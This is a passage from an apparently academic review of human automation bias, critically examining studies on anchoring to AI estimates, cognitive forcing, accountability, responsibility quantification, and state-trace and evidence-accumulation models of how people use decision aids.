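Anchoring also implies that an answer further from the truth will do more damage. Suppose a doctor who would have estimated a risk at 30% gives an AI's figure a weight of 0.4. A figure of 50% moves the estimate to 38%, and a figure of 80% moves it to 50%. But a doctor who sensibly averages the two figures will show the same pattern, because any fixed weight produces a larger move when the gap is larger. The two explanations predict different results only when the advice is implausible. A sensible person should then give it less weight,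 since a huge gap suggests a mistake. The people who counted crowds for Bogert and colleagues gave doubled numbers less weight than accurate ones, but they didn't ignore them.

A number that people know to be worthless provides a cleaner test, because any influence it has is a mistake. Tversky and Kahneman found such an influence using a wheel of fortune, and Rastogi and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Englich, Mussweiler and Strack in which irrelevant numbers influenced the sentences that legal experts proposed. They also cite work by Springer and others in which people trusted an algorithm whose predictions were random, but those people had a reason to use it because the researchers had described it as accurate.

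Neither the wheel study nor the sentencing study shows how much anchoring adds when the number comes from an AI that people have reason to believe. Researchers could measure this by showing a number where the AI's estimate normally appears and telling participants it is a random placeholder.

### Tumour cells and the weight on the AI

Rosbach and colleagues had pathology experts estimate tumour cells first alone and then with an AI, half the time against a countdown, to directly measure anchoring on the AI's figures. The AI, a working system trained on breast cancer images, was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the others.

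The average reliance of 0.51 comes from this formula:

reliance = |final − first| / (|final − AI's estimate| + |final − first|)

The vertical bars mean that only the size of each difference counts, not its direction. If an expert's first estimate is 40%, the AI's estimate is 60% and the expert's second estimate is 30%, reliance is 10 / (30 + 10) = 0.25, although the expert has moved away from the AI's estimate. With the same first two estimates, an expert who ignores the AI and happens to answer 50% the second time scores 0.5.

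Rosbach and colleagues therefore also fitted a statistical model that keeps the direction:

final estimate = constant + 0.55 × first estimate + 0.44 × AI's estimate

They take the 0.44 as evidence of moderate anchoring, but experts who never looked at the AI's estimate could produce a similar result. The expert's first estimate, the AI's estimate and a fresh estimate from the image all contain information about the true percentage. If the expert and the AI are equally accurate and err independently, and the true percentages vary widely, the best prediction of the fresh estimate is the average of the other two. The model would give each a weight of about 0.5, even if the AI had no influence on the expert.

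In reality, experts probably repeat some of their own errors, which would raise the first number and lower the second. Their average error fell when they had the AI, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. A second estimate would not normally be much more accurate than the first, so the experts probably did use the AI's figures. Comparing them with a group that estimated twice without the AI would show how much of the 0.44 is due to the AI.

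The weight depended heavily on the quality of the advice. The estimated weight on the AI's advice was 0.74 when the AI was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. Rosbach and colleagues emphasise that even bad advice had some influence. Experts may have recognised some of the bad advice. The difference could also result from how the researchers sorted the cases, because an expert who looks at the image afresh will tend to give an answer near whichever estimate was closer to the truth.

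Sensible averaging can even explain the effect of the countdown. People should give an adviser more weight when their own judgment is less accurate, and the countdown raised the experts' unaided error from 13.6 to 15.3 points. If the AI's typical error was also 13.6, the best weight on its estimate is:

- without the countdown: 13.6² / (13.6² + 13.6²) = 0.50
- with the countdown: 15.3² / (15.3² + 13.6²) ≈ 0.56

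Measured reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54. The close match depends on a guess about the AI's error, but it shows that a rise of this size is not necessarily a bias.

Harmful switches were equally common with and without the countdown, at 19 of 280 judgments each. In those cases, the final estimates were off by 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, but with so few cases the difference could easily be due to chance.

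The experts always made their first estimates two weeks before they saw the AI's, so the study can't separate anchoring from sensible use of good advice. To demonstrate anchoring, researchers would have to show that the same AI estimate influenced experts more when they saw it before studying the image than when they saw it afterwards.

### Forcing with language models and partial explanations

Later attempts at cognitive forcing have had mixed results. *Who Does What?* (2026), a study of the roles people give language models in decisions, describes an experiment with three designs meant to counter models' invented facts, called read first, highlight and formulate. All three pushed people to consider their own view first. The paper cites this experiment as a sign that forcing can make automation bias worse. One possible reason is that people treat the extra step as their check and then examine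 the model's answer less carefully.

In *AI Watchdog* (2026), a study of decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatry, three forcing designs also failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused among 373 participants, particularly those with a low need for cognition. Thinking first can help only if it gives people a basis for questioning the AI's answer. Someone who can't judge the risk of violence alone may think hard and still have no good reason to disagree.

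Another way to make people think is to give them a partial explanation and leave them to finish the reasoning. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested this with 264 people who looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 who corrected spelling and grammar. Everyone saw a suggested solution with no explanation, a partial one or a full one. Partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but *AI Watchdog* reports that they worked less well than showing the complete solution.

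The full explanation worked better than the partial one. If the benefit came from making people think, the partial one should have done better, so the result suggests that easier checking mattered more, as it did when people could follow a highlighted line through a maze. This supports the effort account, but it also suggests that the best remedy for effort-saving may be to make checking easier rather than to add work.

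### Clinging to one's own answer

Answering first does not remove anchoring if people anchor on their own answer instead of the advice. They may then adjust too little toward good advice, rather than too little away from bad advice. Committing to an answer may also make them more reluctant to change it. This may have happened to the students in Dzindolet and colleagues' study, most of whom chose to be paid for their own answers rather than those of a far more accurate computer.

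*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) found this reluctance to switch to the AI's answer across ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. The AI was right 77% of the time. People adopted its answer in only 34% of the cases where it was right and their initial judgment disagreed with it, and they kept their own answer in 80% of the cases where they had been right and the AI was wrong.

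In every 100 decisions, there were about 21 in which the person's first answer was wrong and the AI was right, and about 13 in which the person was right and the AI was wrong. People missed about 14 chances to correct themselves and made fewer than three harmful switches. They would have been right more often if they had switched to the AI's answer every time they disagreed with it. Without a comparison with people who saw the advice first, we can't tell whether answering first caused this reluctance to switch. But the data show that an interface can reduce overreliance and still leave people worse off, if it makes them keep more wrong answers than right ones.

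Berger and colleagues propose keeping the two judgments completely separate. A person and the AI each answer alone, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. If each person is right with probability p, the AI is right with probability q, and all errors are independent, the final answer is right with probability:

pq + p²(1 − q) + p(1 − p)q

With p = 0.7 and q = 0.8, the method's accuracy is 0.56 + 0.098 + 0.168 ≈ 83%, which is better than either alone. In simulations that recombined recorded judgments, the method was on average 4.5 percentage points more accurate than people with AI advice. It needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

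The simulation also shows that people can agree with a wrong AI without being influenced by it. When the first person was right and the AI was wrong, the second person gave the same answer as the AI 53% of the time without having seen it. Human and AI errors are evidently not independent, because some cases lead both to the wrong answer.

### Separating effort from anchoring

An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying the starting point and the amount of thinking independently. The table shows how this might work with the meals.

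| | AI's suggestion first | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| No required thinking | See the suggestion, then choose | Pick an ingredient within three seconds, then see the suggestion and choose |
| Required thinking | See the suggestion, estimate the carbohydrate in every ingredient, then choose | Estimate the carbohydrate in every ingredient, pick one, then see the suggestion and choose |

If people copy the AI to save effort, those who have to estimate the carbohydrate should follow fewer wrong suggestions, whether they answer before or after seeing the AI's answer. If people are anchored by the AI's answer, those who answer first should follow fewer, even if their own answer was a three-second guess. If neither estimating nor answering first makes much difference, people are probably following the AI because they think it knows better, and the researchers would need to check whether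 that belief is justified.

Responses to correct suggestions matter as much in this test as responses to wrong ones. If answering first makes people think, they should reject more of the wrong suggestions without rejecting many more of the correct ones. If it makes them start from their own answer, they should resist both.

A person's own first answer is both a starting point and a commitment. To separate the two effects, another group could begin with a stranger's three-second guess on the screen. The guess would give them a starting point other than the AI's, but no answer of their own to defend.

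## Whether responsibility for the outcome changes reliance

If people check an aid carelessly because they feel it shares responsibility for mistakes, they should check more carefully when they alone must answer for the outcome. Two works discuss this idea but don't test it. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, describes decision aids as a "moral buffer" that weakens users' sense of responsibility. *Rethinking personhood and agency* argues that people who think of an AI as the decider may follow it without scrutiny and then excuse any harm by saying "the system decided".

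Having to answer for a result, contributing to it and feeling responsible for it are different things. A bookkeeper who signs a program's entries without reading them must answer for all of them, even though she contributed nothing and may feel responsible for only a few. Most experiments that test responsibility as an explanation for over-reliance have varied accountability, the psychologists' term for having to justify a result to someone.

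The account can be added to the formula for when a check pays. Let s be the share of the loss that the bookkeeper feels is hers. A check then seems worthwhile to her if:

(1 − r) × d × s × L > c

The other terms are the program's reliability (r), the chance that a check catches an error (d), the loss from an uncaught error (L) and the time a check takes (c). In the earlier example, any check that took less than 48 seconds was worth making. If she feels that half the loss is the program's, she will make only checks that take less than 24 seconds. But doubling L would bring the limit back to 48 seconds without changing how she divides the blame. An experiment that raises people's loss from an error can therefore make them check more even if they never felt that the aid shared the responsibility. Some of the experiments on effort raise this loss through bonus pay.

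### Answering for accuracy, speed or tracking

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and automation bias*, tested how accountability affected 181 people using an automated aid in a simulated flight task. They told one group that nobody was recording its performance. They told each of four other groups that it would have to justify a different result: its overall performance, accuracy, speed or tracking of a moving target.

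People accountable for overall performance or accuracy made fewer omission and commission errors than the group without accountability, and they checked the aid more. People accountable for speed or tracking did not show these improvements, although they also expected to have to justify themselves. So expecting to justify themselves was not enough to reduce people's errors, and the effect depended on what they were accountable for.

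The effort account explains this easily. People who must justify their accuracy have accuracy as a goal and a reason to work for it, whereas people who must justify their tracking have a reason to watch the target instead of the gauges. The responsibility account can explain it too, if the accuracy group took back responsibility for noticing events while the tracking group left that to the aid. Another group, told that accuracy was the most important goal but not required to justify anything, could have helped to separate the two accounts. If that group had improved as much, the goal alone would have been enough to produce the improvement.

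The comparison group may also have exaggerated the effect. People in experiments usually expect someone to evaluate them, and those told that nobody is recording their performance may try less hard. Most people at work assume that somebody could notice their mistakes, so making them formally accountable might have a smaller effect.

In the experiment by Mosier and colleagues with professional pilots, manipulating accountability did not significantly change how the pilots performed. But pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, also found less bias among people who saw themselves as accountable. Perhaps the manipulation failed because pilots already felt accountable for a flight. The link with pilots' own reports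 is weaker evidence than an experimental effect would be, because a conscientious pilot is likely both to feel accountable and to check, and a pilot who has just checked everything may feel more accountable as a result.

*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a smaller experiment, in which 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the worse aid made more errors, but only if they were not held accountable. Accountable students may have relied less on the worse aid, or they may have searched harder regardless of its advice. With about 13 students in each of the four groups, the experiment could also have been too small to detect a moderate difference between the accountable groups.

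### A legal reminder for recruiters

In *Check the box!*, Kupfer and colleagues (2023) compared a reminder of responsibility with a warning about errors. They asked 93 people, mostly psychology students, to act as recruiters. For each of two jobs, participants chose five of ten applicants with the help of a dashboard that rated them all. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one whose degree it had failed to recognise. Participants could discover these errors only by opening the applicants' own pages.

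All participants read a description of the dashboard. One group also read that similar systems make errors and that it was essential to verify the ratings. Another group read that European data protection law gives applicants a right not to be subject to a purely automated decision, so participants had to verify the ratings. This group also read, "You are responsible for the selection decision," and expected to answer questions about its reasoning afterwards.

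| First job | Description only | Error warning | Responsibility reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 28 | 33 | 32 |
| Visits to applicants' main pages | 7.4 | 8.1 | 7.4 |
| Visits to pages with further detail | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Suitable applicants chosen (out of 5) | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |

The warning significantly increased visits to the detailed pages, but the reminder did not. Neither led people to choose significantly better applicants for either job. These choices may be a poor measure of how useful the instructions are, because every group chose more than four suitable applicants out of five on average and had little room to improve.

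The experiment was too small to show whether reminders of responsibility work less well than warnings. People who read the reminder visited 2.15 more detailed pages than people who read only the description, with a 95% interval from about four fewer to eight more. That range includes the warning's estimated effect of 6.86 more pages. Because visits varied so much between people, the experiment would have needed more than 300 participants in each group to reliably detect an effect of two pages.

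It is also unclear how much the reminder changed people's sense of responsibility. Kupfer and colleagues asked participants whether they had checked the ratings because they felt responsible under data protection law. Those who had read the reminder agreed more, at 3.50 on a five-point scale compared with 2.64 for the description-only group. But only they had read about the law, and the question combined checking with feeling responsible. Someone in the description-only group who felt fully responsible and checked everything could still have disagreed, because the law was not their reason for checking.

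Kupfer and colleagues suggest that accountability might help only when people must account for how they decide, not for the outcome. That doesn't fit their own experiment well, since participants expected questions about their reasoning. It also doesn't fit the flight experiment, where holding people accountable for accuracy, which is an outcome, reduced errors. A simpler possibility is that everyone already felt responsible. All the participants played recruiters who made the final choice, and nobody told the description-only group that its performance did not count.

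Even if the reminder had worked, the cause would have been uncertain. The reminder told people to verify the ratings, warned them that they would face questions, and told them they were responsible. Any one of these could have made them more careful.

### How much people contribute and how much they think they do

People may feel less responsible when they use a good aid simply because they contribute less to the result. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed a way to calculate that contribution from how well the aid's verdicts predict the person's decisions:

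contribution = H(X|Y) / H(X)

X is the person's decision and Y is the aid's verdict. H(X) is the entropy of the decisions, a measure of how hard they are to predict, and H(X|Y) is the entropy that remains once the aid's verdict is known. Suppose an inspector rejects half of all items and agrees with the aid nine times out of ten, whichever verdict it gives. Then:

- H(X) = 1
- H(X|Y) = −0.9 × log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47
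- contribution ≈ 47%

An inspector who always copies the aid contributes 0%, and one whose decisions are unrelated to the aid's verdicts contributes 100%.

The model can also use the accuracy of the person and the aid to calculate how much someone would contribute if they combined their own judgment with the aid's advice as well as possible. It assumes that this ideal person knows both accuracies and that neither changes over time.

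In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), the same researchers compared this ideal with what people did. Sixty students in Tel Aviv played factory inspectors who had to spot defective items, shown as rectangles that tended to be longer than the good ones. A red or green light showed an automated aid's classification of each item. Each student used two aids, one right 69% of the time and the other 87%. For half the students, the rectangles were so hard to tell apart that even the best judgment without the light would have been right only about 69% of the time. For the other half, the rectangles were easier to tell apart, and the best judgment would have been right about 87% of the time.

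After working with each aid, the students rated how much they had relied on the light and how much it had contributed. The last column gives these ratings on a scale where 7 means the student felt they had contributed the most.

| Student's own accuracy | Aid's accuracy | Ideal contribution | Actual contribution | Felt contribution (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69% | 69% | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| 69% | 87% | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
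| 87% | 69% | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| 87% | 87% | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The ratings follow the same order as the actual contributions. Douer and Meyer conclude that people judged their contributions quite accurately, but four averages on different scales can show only that people ranked the situations correctly.

Students felt least responsible when their own ability was weak and the aid was good, yet they relied on the aid too little in that condition. They contributed 46% when the ideal was 12%, and would have been more accurate if they had ignored the rectangles and copied the aid's light. This is the opposite of what we would expect if feeling less responsible led to overreliance. Douer and Meyer attribute the underreliance to students overestimating their own ability.

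This is not strong evidence against the responsibility account. The rectangle was already on the screen, so students could save little effort by leaving the work to the aid. The questions were also about contribution, not blame. But the results show that people who feel less responsible can rely on an aid too little as well as too much.

A low score doesn't prove that someone copied the aid, because the calculation treats all agreement with the aid as a smaller contribution by the person. An accurate student who covered up the light would still agree with an accurate aid on most items, since both would usually be right. Using the accuracy figures in the table, that student would score about 78% instead of 100%.

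In a further experiment, Douer and Meyer used an aid that was just as good at telling defective items from good ones but was set to give far more alarms. It flagged nearly all the defective items but also 65% of the good ones, so only about half of its alarms were right. Under the model, a weak inspector's ideal contribution then rises from 12% to 73%. A good aid can thus leave people with a lot to decide if its designers and users disagree about which mistakes matter most.

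Other people may not assign blame according to contribution. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, observers judged a supervisor more responsible, and more deserving of punishment, when the AI was supervised than when it was fully autonomous. An inspector whose ideal contribution is 12% might still get most of the blame for a bad item. Researchers can therefore test the responsibility account by changing who takes the blame without changing how much anyone contributes.

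### Explanations, trust and responsibility

A recent experiment appears to support the responsibility account more directly. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people recruited online to judge whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants then saw an AI's verdict and could revise their answer. The researchers had altered some of the AI's inputs so that it was right only half the time. The AI also showed 102 of the participants how the car's features had affected its verdict.

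Over the 12 cars, participants switched once, on average, from a right answer to the AI's wrong one. After the last car, they rated how transparent and competent the AI was and how responsible it was for the outcome.

Matschak and colleagues then used mediation analysis, a statistical method that tries to divide an effect into the steps that produced it. People who saw explanations rated the AI as more transparent, and people who found it more transparent trusted it more and gave it more responsibility. Higher ratings for trust and responsibility were each associated with more harmful switches. But among people with the same trust and responsibility ratings, those who found the AI more transparent made fewer harmful switches. Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations can help people spot errors but also lead them to accept errors by encouraging them to trust the AI and shift responsibility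 to it.

Only the explanations were randomly assigned. Seeing them had a correlation of 0.10 with responsibility, 0.10 with trust and 0.11 with harmful switches. Among 200 people, chance alone often produces correlations of that size. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that explanations shifted responsibility to the AI or increased harmful switches.

The estimated effect through responsibility is small in any case. Multiplying the coefficients for its three steps gives 0.19 × 0.66 × 0.33 ≈ 0.04. If the coefficients are standardised, as they appear to be, that is about one extra harmful switch for every nine people who see explanations.

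Even a strong mediation path would not show that feeling less responsible causes overreliance. Suppose explanations lead 10 more people in every 100 to hold an AI responsible, and people who hold it responsible make one more harmful switch than people who don't. Mediation analysis multiplies 0.1 by 1 and attributes 0.1 harmful switches per person to responsibility. That is correct only if holding the AI responsible caused the extra switches. If people switched first and then held the AI responsible for the result, the true figure is zero, but the calculation still gives 0.1. It also gives 0.1 if people who like AI both switch more and give it more credit.

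The wording of the questions makes it quite plausible that reliance on the AI came first and influenced how participants assigned responsibility. Participants rated statements such as "I feel that this outcome is largely due to the AI's estimation" and said whether the AI should get credit for most of what they had accomplished. Someone who had adopted many of the AI's answers would be right to agree, even if they had felt fully responsible while deciding.

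Douer and Meyer also used mediation analysis, but they treated people's actual contribution as a cause of how responsible they felt. They found that this feeling depended more on how good people thought the aid was than on their actual contribution. Matschak and colleagues treated the feeling as a cause of the behaviour. Both studies collected the ratings after the task, so the data cannot show which direction is right. Matschak and colleagues tested other models, including one in which trust and responsibility influenced each other, but these tests do not show whether the switches came before the feeling.

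The same problem affects the correlation that Skitka found between commission errors and off-loading responsibility, because those students also gave their ratings afterwards.

### Changing only who answers for errors

A clean test would give everyone the same goal, pay and information about the aid, and vary only who is accountable for errors. *Owning what one did not make*, a theoretical paper about creative work with AI, adds that people's assigned duties and their authority to release the work should also stay the same. Otherwise, people may feel less accountable because they were given less to do.

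None of the studies described here meets these conditions. The flight experiment changed people's goals along with their accountability, and the recruiting experiment combined responsibility with an instruction to verify. The 2026 experiment varied explanations and measured responsibility without varying it. No study varied legal liability, the requirement to sign off a decision or the sharing of blame while keeping everything else the same. Skitka's experiment with pairs of students came closest to testing shared blame. Adding a second crew member made no significant difference to errors, but that person could also notice what the first missed.

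Researchers could vary whether anyone else is also held responsible for errors while keeping each person's own loss the same. Suppose people review invoice entries made by a program. They lose 20 pence for each wrong entry they approve, and a report later lists those errors under their names. Researchers tell half the reviewers that the software company will also pay a penalty for each error and appear beside them in the report.

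Under the effort account, both groups should check equally often, because a check takes the same time and an error costs the reviewer the same 20 pence. Under the responsibility account, reviewers should check less when the company is also held responsible for errors. The researchers would have to tell both groups how accurate the program is, because people might otherwise assume that a company that pays for its errors makes better software. Before the work begins, they would also need to ask reviewers who is to blame for a wrong entry, so that what the reviewers go on to do can't influence their answers.

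A record of which invoices each reviewer opened would show whether any extra errors came from opening fewer invoices. If reviewers opened just as many but approved more wrong entries, they might be reading the invoices less carefully, or be more willing to approve doubtful entries because somebody else would share the blame.

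## Models that combine several mechanisms

People in the same experiment can follow the same wrong advice for different reasons. In Manzey's simulator, some students followed the wrong diagnosis after an incomplete check, some followed it after a complete check, and one knew that the readings contradicted the diagnosis. Either several mechanisms caused these mistakes, or one mechanism led to different mistakes. Psychologists have modeled both possibilities, some with diagrams and some with equations.

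### Parasuraman and Manzey's model

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review combined complacency and automation bias in one diagram, with attention at its centre. The diagram begins with a person's tendency to be complacent about a particular system. This tendency depends on how reliable the system is, how steady that reliability is and how much of the work the system does. It also depends on personal characteristics, such as attitude to technology, and on the person's experience with the system.

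The tendency does no harm by itself. A hospital pharmacist who has used her program for a year without trouble may still open each patient's record on a quiet morning. When there is a queue at the counter, or at the end of a night shift, she is more likely to skip the record or to look at the blood test without taking it in. Her workload and tiredness have turned the tendency into reduced attention. If the program's dose is right, nobody will notice any difference. If the dose is wrong, she will approve it, and if the program hasn't warned her about a dangerous combination of drugs, she will miss that too. In this model, commission and omission errors therefore have the same cause.

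Two feedback loops change the tendency over time. It strengthens with every day that passes without a visible error and weakens with every failure the pharmacist notices. A failure she doesn't notice probably strengthens it, just as a success would.

The first loop also implies that people will miss a larger share of a more reliable aid's errors, because they see fewer failures. Even so, fewer errors can get through in total. Suppose one program gets 20 of every 1,000 doses wrong and the pharmacist catches 80% of those errors, while another gets two wrong and she catches only 40%. She approves four wrong doses per 1,000 with the first program and about one with the second.

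Evidence for the loops is mixed. Seeing the aid fail made Manzey's student participants less likely to follow it later, as the second loop predicts, but a longer run of correct diagnoses did not make them more complacent.

Parasuraman and Manzey exclude two kinds of error from the model: discounting evidence that the person has understood, and errors by people who lack the knowledge to check, like those who could not apply the accounting rules in Beck and colleagues' tables. Discounting is the authority account's main prediction, so that prediction is outside the model. A study that found a lot of discounting would limit the model's importance without contradicting it. The model also doesn't settle whether attention drifts away or people withdraw it to save effort.

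### Whether the model rules out rational reliance

Parasuraman and Manzey argued that some participants in these experiments were complacent, rather than sensibly checking a reliable aid less often. Their evidence came from the simulator studies, which used a complete check of each diagnosis as the benchmark, although a complete check is not always the best one.

Suppose an aid is right 95% of the time and a wrong repair costs four minutes. Checking the first two readings takes eight seconds and reveals 80% of errors. A third reading takes another four seconds and reveals the other 20%. The average time each step saves is:

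- first two readings: 0.05 × 0.8 × 240 = 9.6 seconds, for a cost of eight
- third reading: 0.05 × 0.2 × 240 = 2.4 seconds, for a cost of four

The best policy is to open two readings and stop, but anyone who did this would count as complacent under the simulator's benchmark. The researchers had told the students to check every diagnosis, so a student who stopped early disobeyed an instruction but did not necessarily make a poor trade-off.

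The studies provide evidence against rational reliance, but it comes from the small group of students who opened every reading and missed the contradiction, not from the skipped checks.

### Testing for a single process

State-trace analysis can test whether one underlying quantity can explain two outcomes. Researchers measure both outcomes in several conditions and plot one against the other. If a single quantity drives both, all the points must lie on one curve that always rises or always falls. The curve can otherwise have any shape, so researchers don't have to know how strongly the quantity affects each outcome.

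In this invented example, some people have a heavy workload and some have seen the aid fail early on.

| Condition | Problems missed | Wrong instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| Light workload, early failure | 10% | 20% |
| Light workload, no failure | 20% | 45% |
| Heavy workload, early failure | 30% | 55% |
| Heavy workload, no failure | 40% | 60% |

An early failure reduces wrong actions by 25 points under a light workload but by only five under a heavy one, while it reduces missed problems by ten points under both. One quantity, such as how rarely people look at the gauges, could produce all these results, because the two error rates rise together across the four conditions, along a single curve that is steep at first and then flattens. The results therefore don't show that the two errors have different causes.

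Now suppose the third row had been 30% and 35%. Compared with the second row, people would miss more problems, which implies that they are less careful, but follow fewer wrong instructions, which implies that they are more careful. A change in a single quantity can't explain both differences, so at least two things must have changed.

Skitka's training experiment could not settle whether omission errors (missed problems) and commission errors (wrong actions) share a cause. Explaining the bias to participants reduced commission errors but left omission errors about the same. When commission errors are plotted against omission errors, the training groups therefore fall almost on a vertical line. A single steep curve could pass through them, which is consistent with a shared cause. Ruling that out would have required another condition whose results fell off the curve, for example one that increased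 omission errors while commission errors stayed low.

*Examining single- and multiple-process theories of trust in automation* (Rice, 2009) applied the method to people's trust in a diagnostic aid. In a companion study, *Providing Evidence of a Multiple-Process Model of Trust in Automation* (Rice and Hunt, 2009), people decided whether an enemy target was present in a series of images, much as a drone operator might, and the aid gave its recommendation before each image appeared. The experiment varied how reliable the aid was and whether its errors were false alarms or misses. Earlier research had found that false alarms mainly make people less willing to act on an alarm, while misses mainly make them less willing to trust the absence of one. Both studies concluded that a single process could not explain how people used the aid. Rice and Hunt compared four theoretical models and called the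 evidence for a multiple-process model conclusive.

The result is good evidence against the idea that people have one overall level of trust in an aid, which goes up or down with every error. It is much weaker evidence that several of the five explanations are at work, because a perfectly sensible person would produce the same pattern. Suppose half the images contain a target, and two aids are each right 75% of the time:

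| | Aid with many false alarms | Aid with many misses |
|---|---|---|
| Targets that set off an alarm | 95% | 55% |
| Empty images that set off an alarm | 45% | 5% |
| Alarms that are right | 68% | 92% |
| Silences that are right | 92% | 68% |

Someone who has learned these figures should act on the second aid's alarms more often than the first's, and rely less on its silence. Raising the overall reliability of either aid would increase both responses. The points would not lie on one curve, even though the person has only learned how reliable each signal is. State-trace analysis shows how many quantities vary, which can differ from the number of mechanisms because a single mechanism can depend on two quantities.

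*Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, which tested 88 people on a flight task with a separate warning system, proposes that trust affects people's use of an aid only when they face an obvious choice about whether to depend on it and have something to lose. An alarm presents such a choice, but silence usually doesn't, so people may get used to silence without forming any opinion of the system.

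Researchers could learn more about the five explanations from this method if they measured different outcomes. They could vary the workload and the effort that checking takes, then plot the share of readings people open against the share of wrong diagnoses they follow. If both factors matter only because they change how much people check, the points should lie on one falling curve. If a heavy workload also makes people fail to take in readings they open, some busy groups should open more readings than less busy groups and still follow more wrong diagnoses.

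Chance can push a point off the curve, so the test needs precise averages. Points that lie on a single curve also don't prove a single process, because two processes that always change together would give the same plot.

### What response times add

Evidence-accumulation models use both people's answers and the time they take to give them. In these models, evidence for each possible answer builds up, and the first total to reach a threshold determines the response. An aid could give its answer a head start, speed up the build-up of evidence for that answer or slow it down for the other one. All three can produce the same error, but with different response times.

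Suppose two aircraft are on course to come too close to each other. A decision requires 100 units of evidence, and someone looking at the screen gathers evidence for "conflict" at 50 units a second and for "no conflict" at 30. The aid wrongly recommends "no conflict".

| Effect of the aid | Time to reach "conflict" | Time to reach "no conflict" | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 s | 3.3 s | Right, after 2.0 s |
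| "No conflict" starts at 50 | 2.0 s | 1.7 s | Wrong, after 1.7 s |
| Evidence for "no conflict" builds up at 60 a second | 2.0 s | 1.7 s | Wrong, after 1.7 s |
| Evidence for "conflict" builds up at 25 a second | 4.0 s | 3.3 s | Wrong, after 3.3 s |

Slower uptake is easy to tell apart from the other two because the person answers later. A head start and faster uptake lead to the same answer time here, but to different times when the screen itself offers little support for the aid's answer. If that evidence builds up at only ten units a second, a person with the head start still needs five seconds to answer, while a person who takes in an extra 30 units a second needs only 2.5. Researchers therefore need many decisions from each person, including hard and easy ones.

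In *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*, Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues (2021) had 24 people each make 2,400 decisions about whether two aircraft would pass within five nautical miles of each other. The aircraft were flying toward an intersection at the same altitude, and participants had eight seconds to decide. For half the decisions, an aid that was right 90% of the time displayed its answer beside each aircraft.

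| | No aid | Correct advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 89% | 94% | 73% |
| Average time for a correct decision | 2.0 s | 2.1 s | 2.5 s |

Correct advice made people more accurate but no faster, whereas a head start for the recommended answer, or faster uptake of evidence for it, would also have made them faster. Wrong advice slowed the people who resisted it. In the fitted model, most of the aid's influence came from slower uptake of evidence for the answer it had not recommended. Evidence for the recommended answer built up only slightly faster. The data did not support a version of the model in which the advice gave its answer a head start.

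If the aid works mainly by slowing the build-up of evidence against its answer, it can't trigger a decision by itself, because people still have to see something on the screen that favours that answer. Strickland and colleagues consider this a sensible way to use an imperfect aid, since it improves accuracy with little risk that people will copy the aid blindly. People who gained more accuracy from correct advice also tended to lose more from wrong advice (r = 0.79), as they would if one setting controlled both.

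By the experiment's own scoring, however, participants seem to have used the aid too much. They gained a point for a correct decision and lost one for most mistakes, but lost nine for accepting wrong advice. From the averages above, the score per decision was:

- using the aid as they did: 0.919 − 9 × 0.027 − 0.054 ≈ 0.62
- ignoring it: 0.89 − 9 × 0.011 − 0.099 ≈ 0.69

Participants made more correct decisions with the aid (92% compared with 89%), but too many of their remaining errors came from accepting wrong advice, which cost nine times as much as the other kind of error. This is not clear evidence of bias, because the researchers told them only that accepting wrong advice would cost substantially more, not how much more.

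The same group found a different pattern with a more accurate aid. In *Automated decision aids* (Strickland, Loft and colleagues, 2023), people did a similar task with an aid that was right either 75% or 95% of the time. Advice from the 75% aid mostly affected how they weighed the evidence on the screen. With the 95% aid, they counted the advice itself as evidence for its answer, which can give an aid more direct control over a decision. People who did this more also trusted the aid more.

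A 95% reliable aid deserves more weight than a 75% reliable one, so this result may not support the authority account. If conflicts are as common as safe passes, the 95% aid's advice makes its answer 19 times as likely as the alternative, compared with three times for the 75% aid. The study shows that people can use advice differently depending on its reliability, but not that they gave the better aid more weight than it deserved.

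The parts of these models match the five explanations only loosely. A head start resembles anchoring, and a lower threshold resembles saving effort, since the person stops sooner. Slower uptake of contradicting evidence fits the attention account best. But evidence could build up slowly because people didn't look at it, looked without taking it in, or judged it less believable once the aid had disagreed. Response times can't separate these causes, so a complete test would also record where people looked.

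Results on other tasks also differ. In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* (2025), people looked for broken bones on X-rays with advice that supposedly came from an algorithm or a person. They took longer over the algorithm's advice. In the model, this came from a higher threshold, meaning that they wanted more evidence before deciding, whereas deference to machines should have lowered the threshold. *A race to belief* (2025) studied how 102 students chose between an AI and a human informant, which is a different behaviour from following an informant that is wrong. The students favoured the AI on questions of knowledge and the human on social ones. In both cases the preference came from how fast evidence built up, with almost no head start for either informant.

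*An Expert Guide to Planning Experimental Tasks For Evidence Accumulation Modeling* (Boag and colleagues, 2025) warns that valid conclusions depend on a close match between the task and the model's assumptions. Judging two aircraft in a couple of seconds fits the idea of a race between two answers. Reading a mammogram or discussing a contract with a chatbot fits much less well, because people can search, pause, change their minds and give answers other than yes or no.

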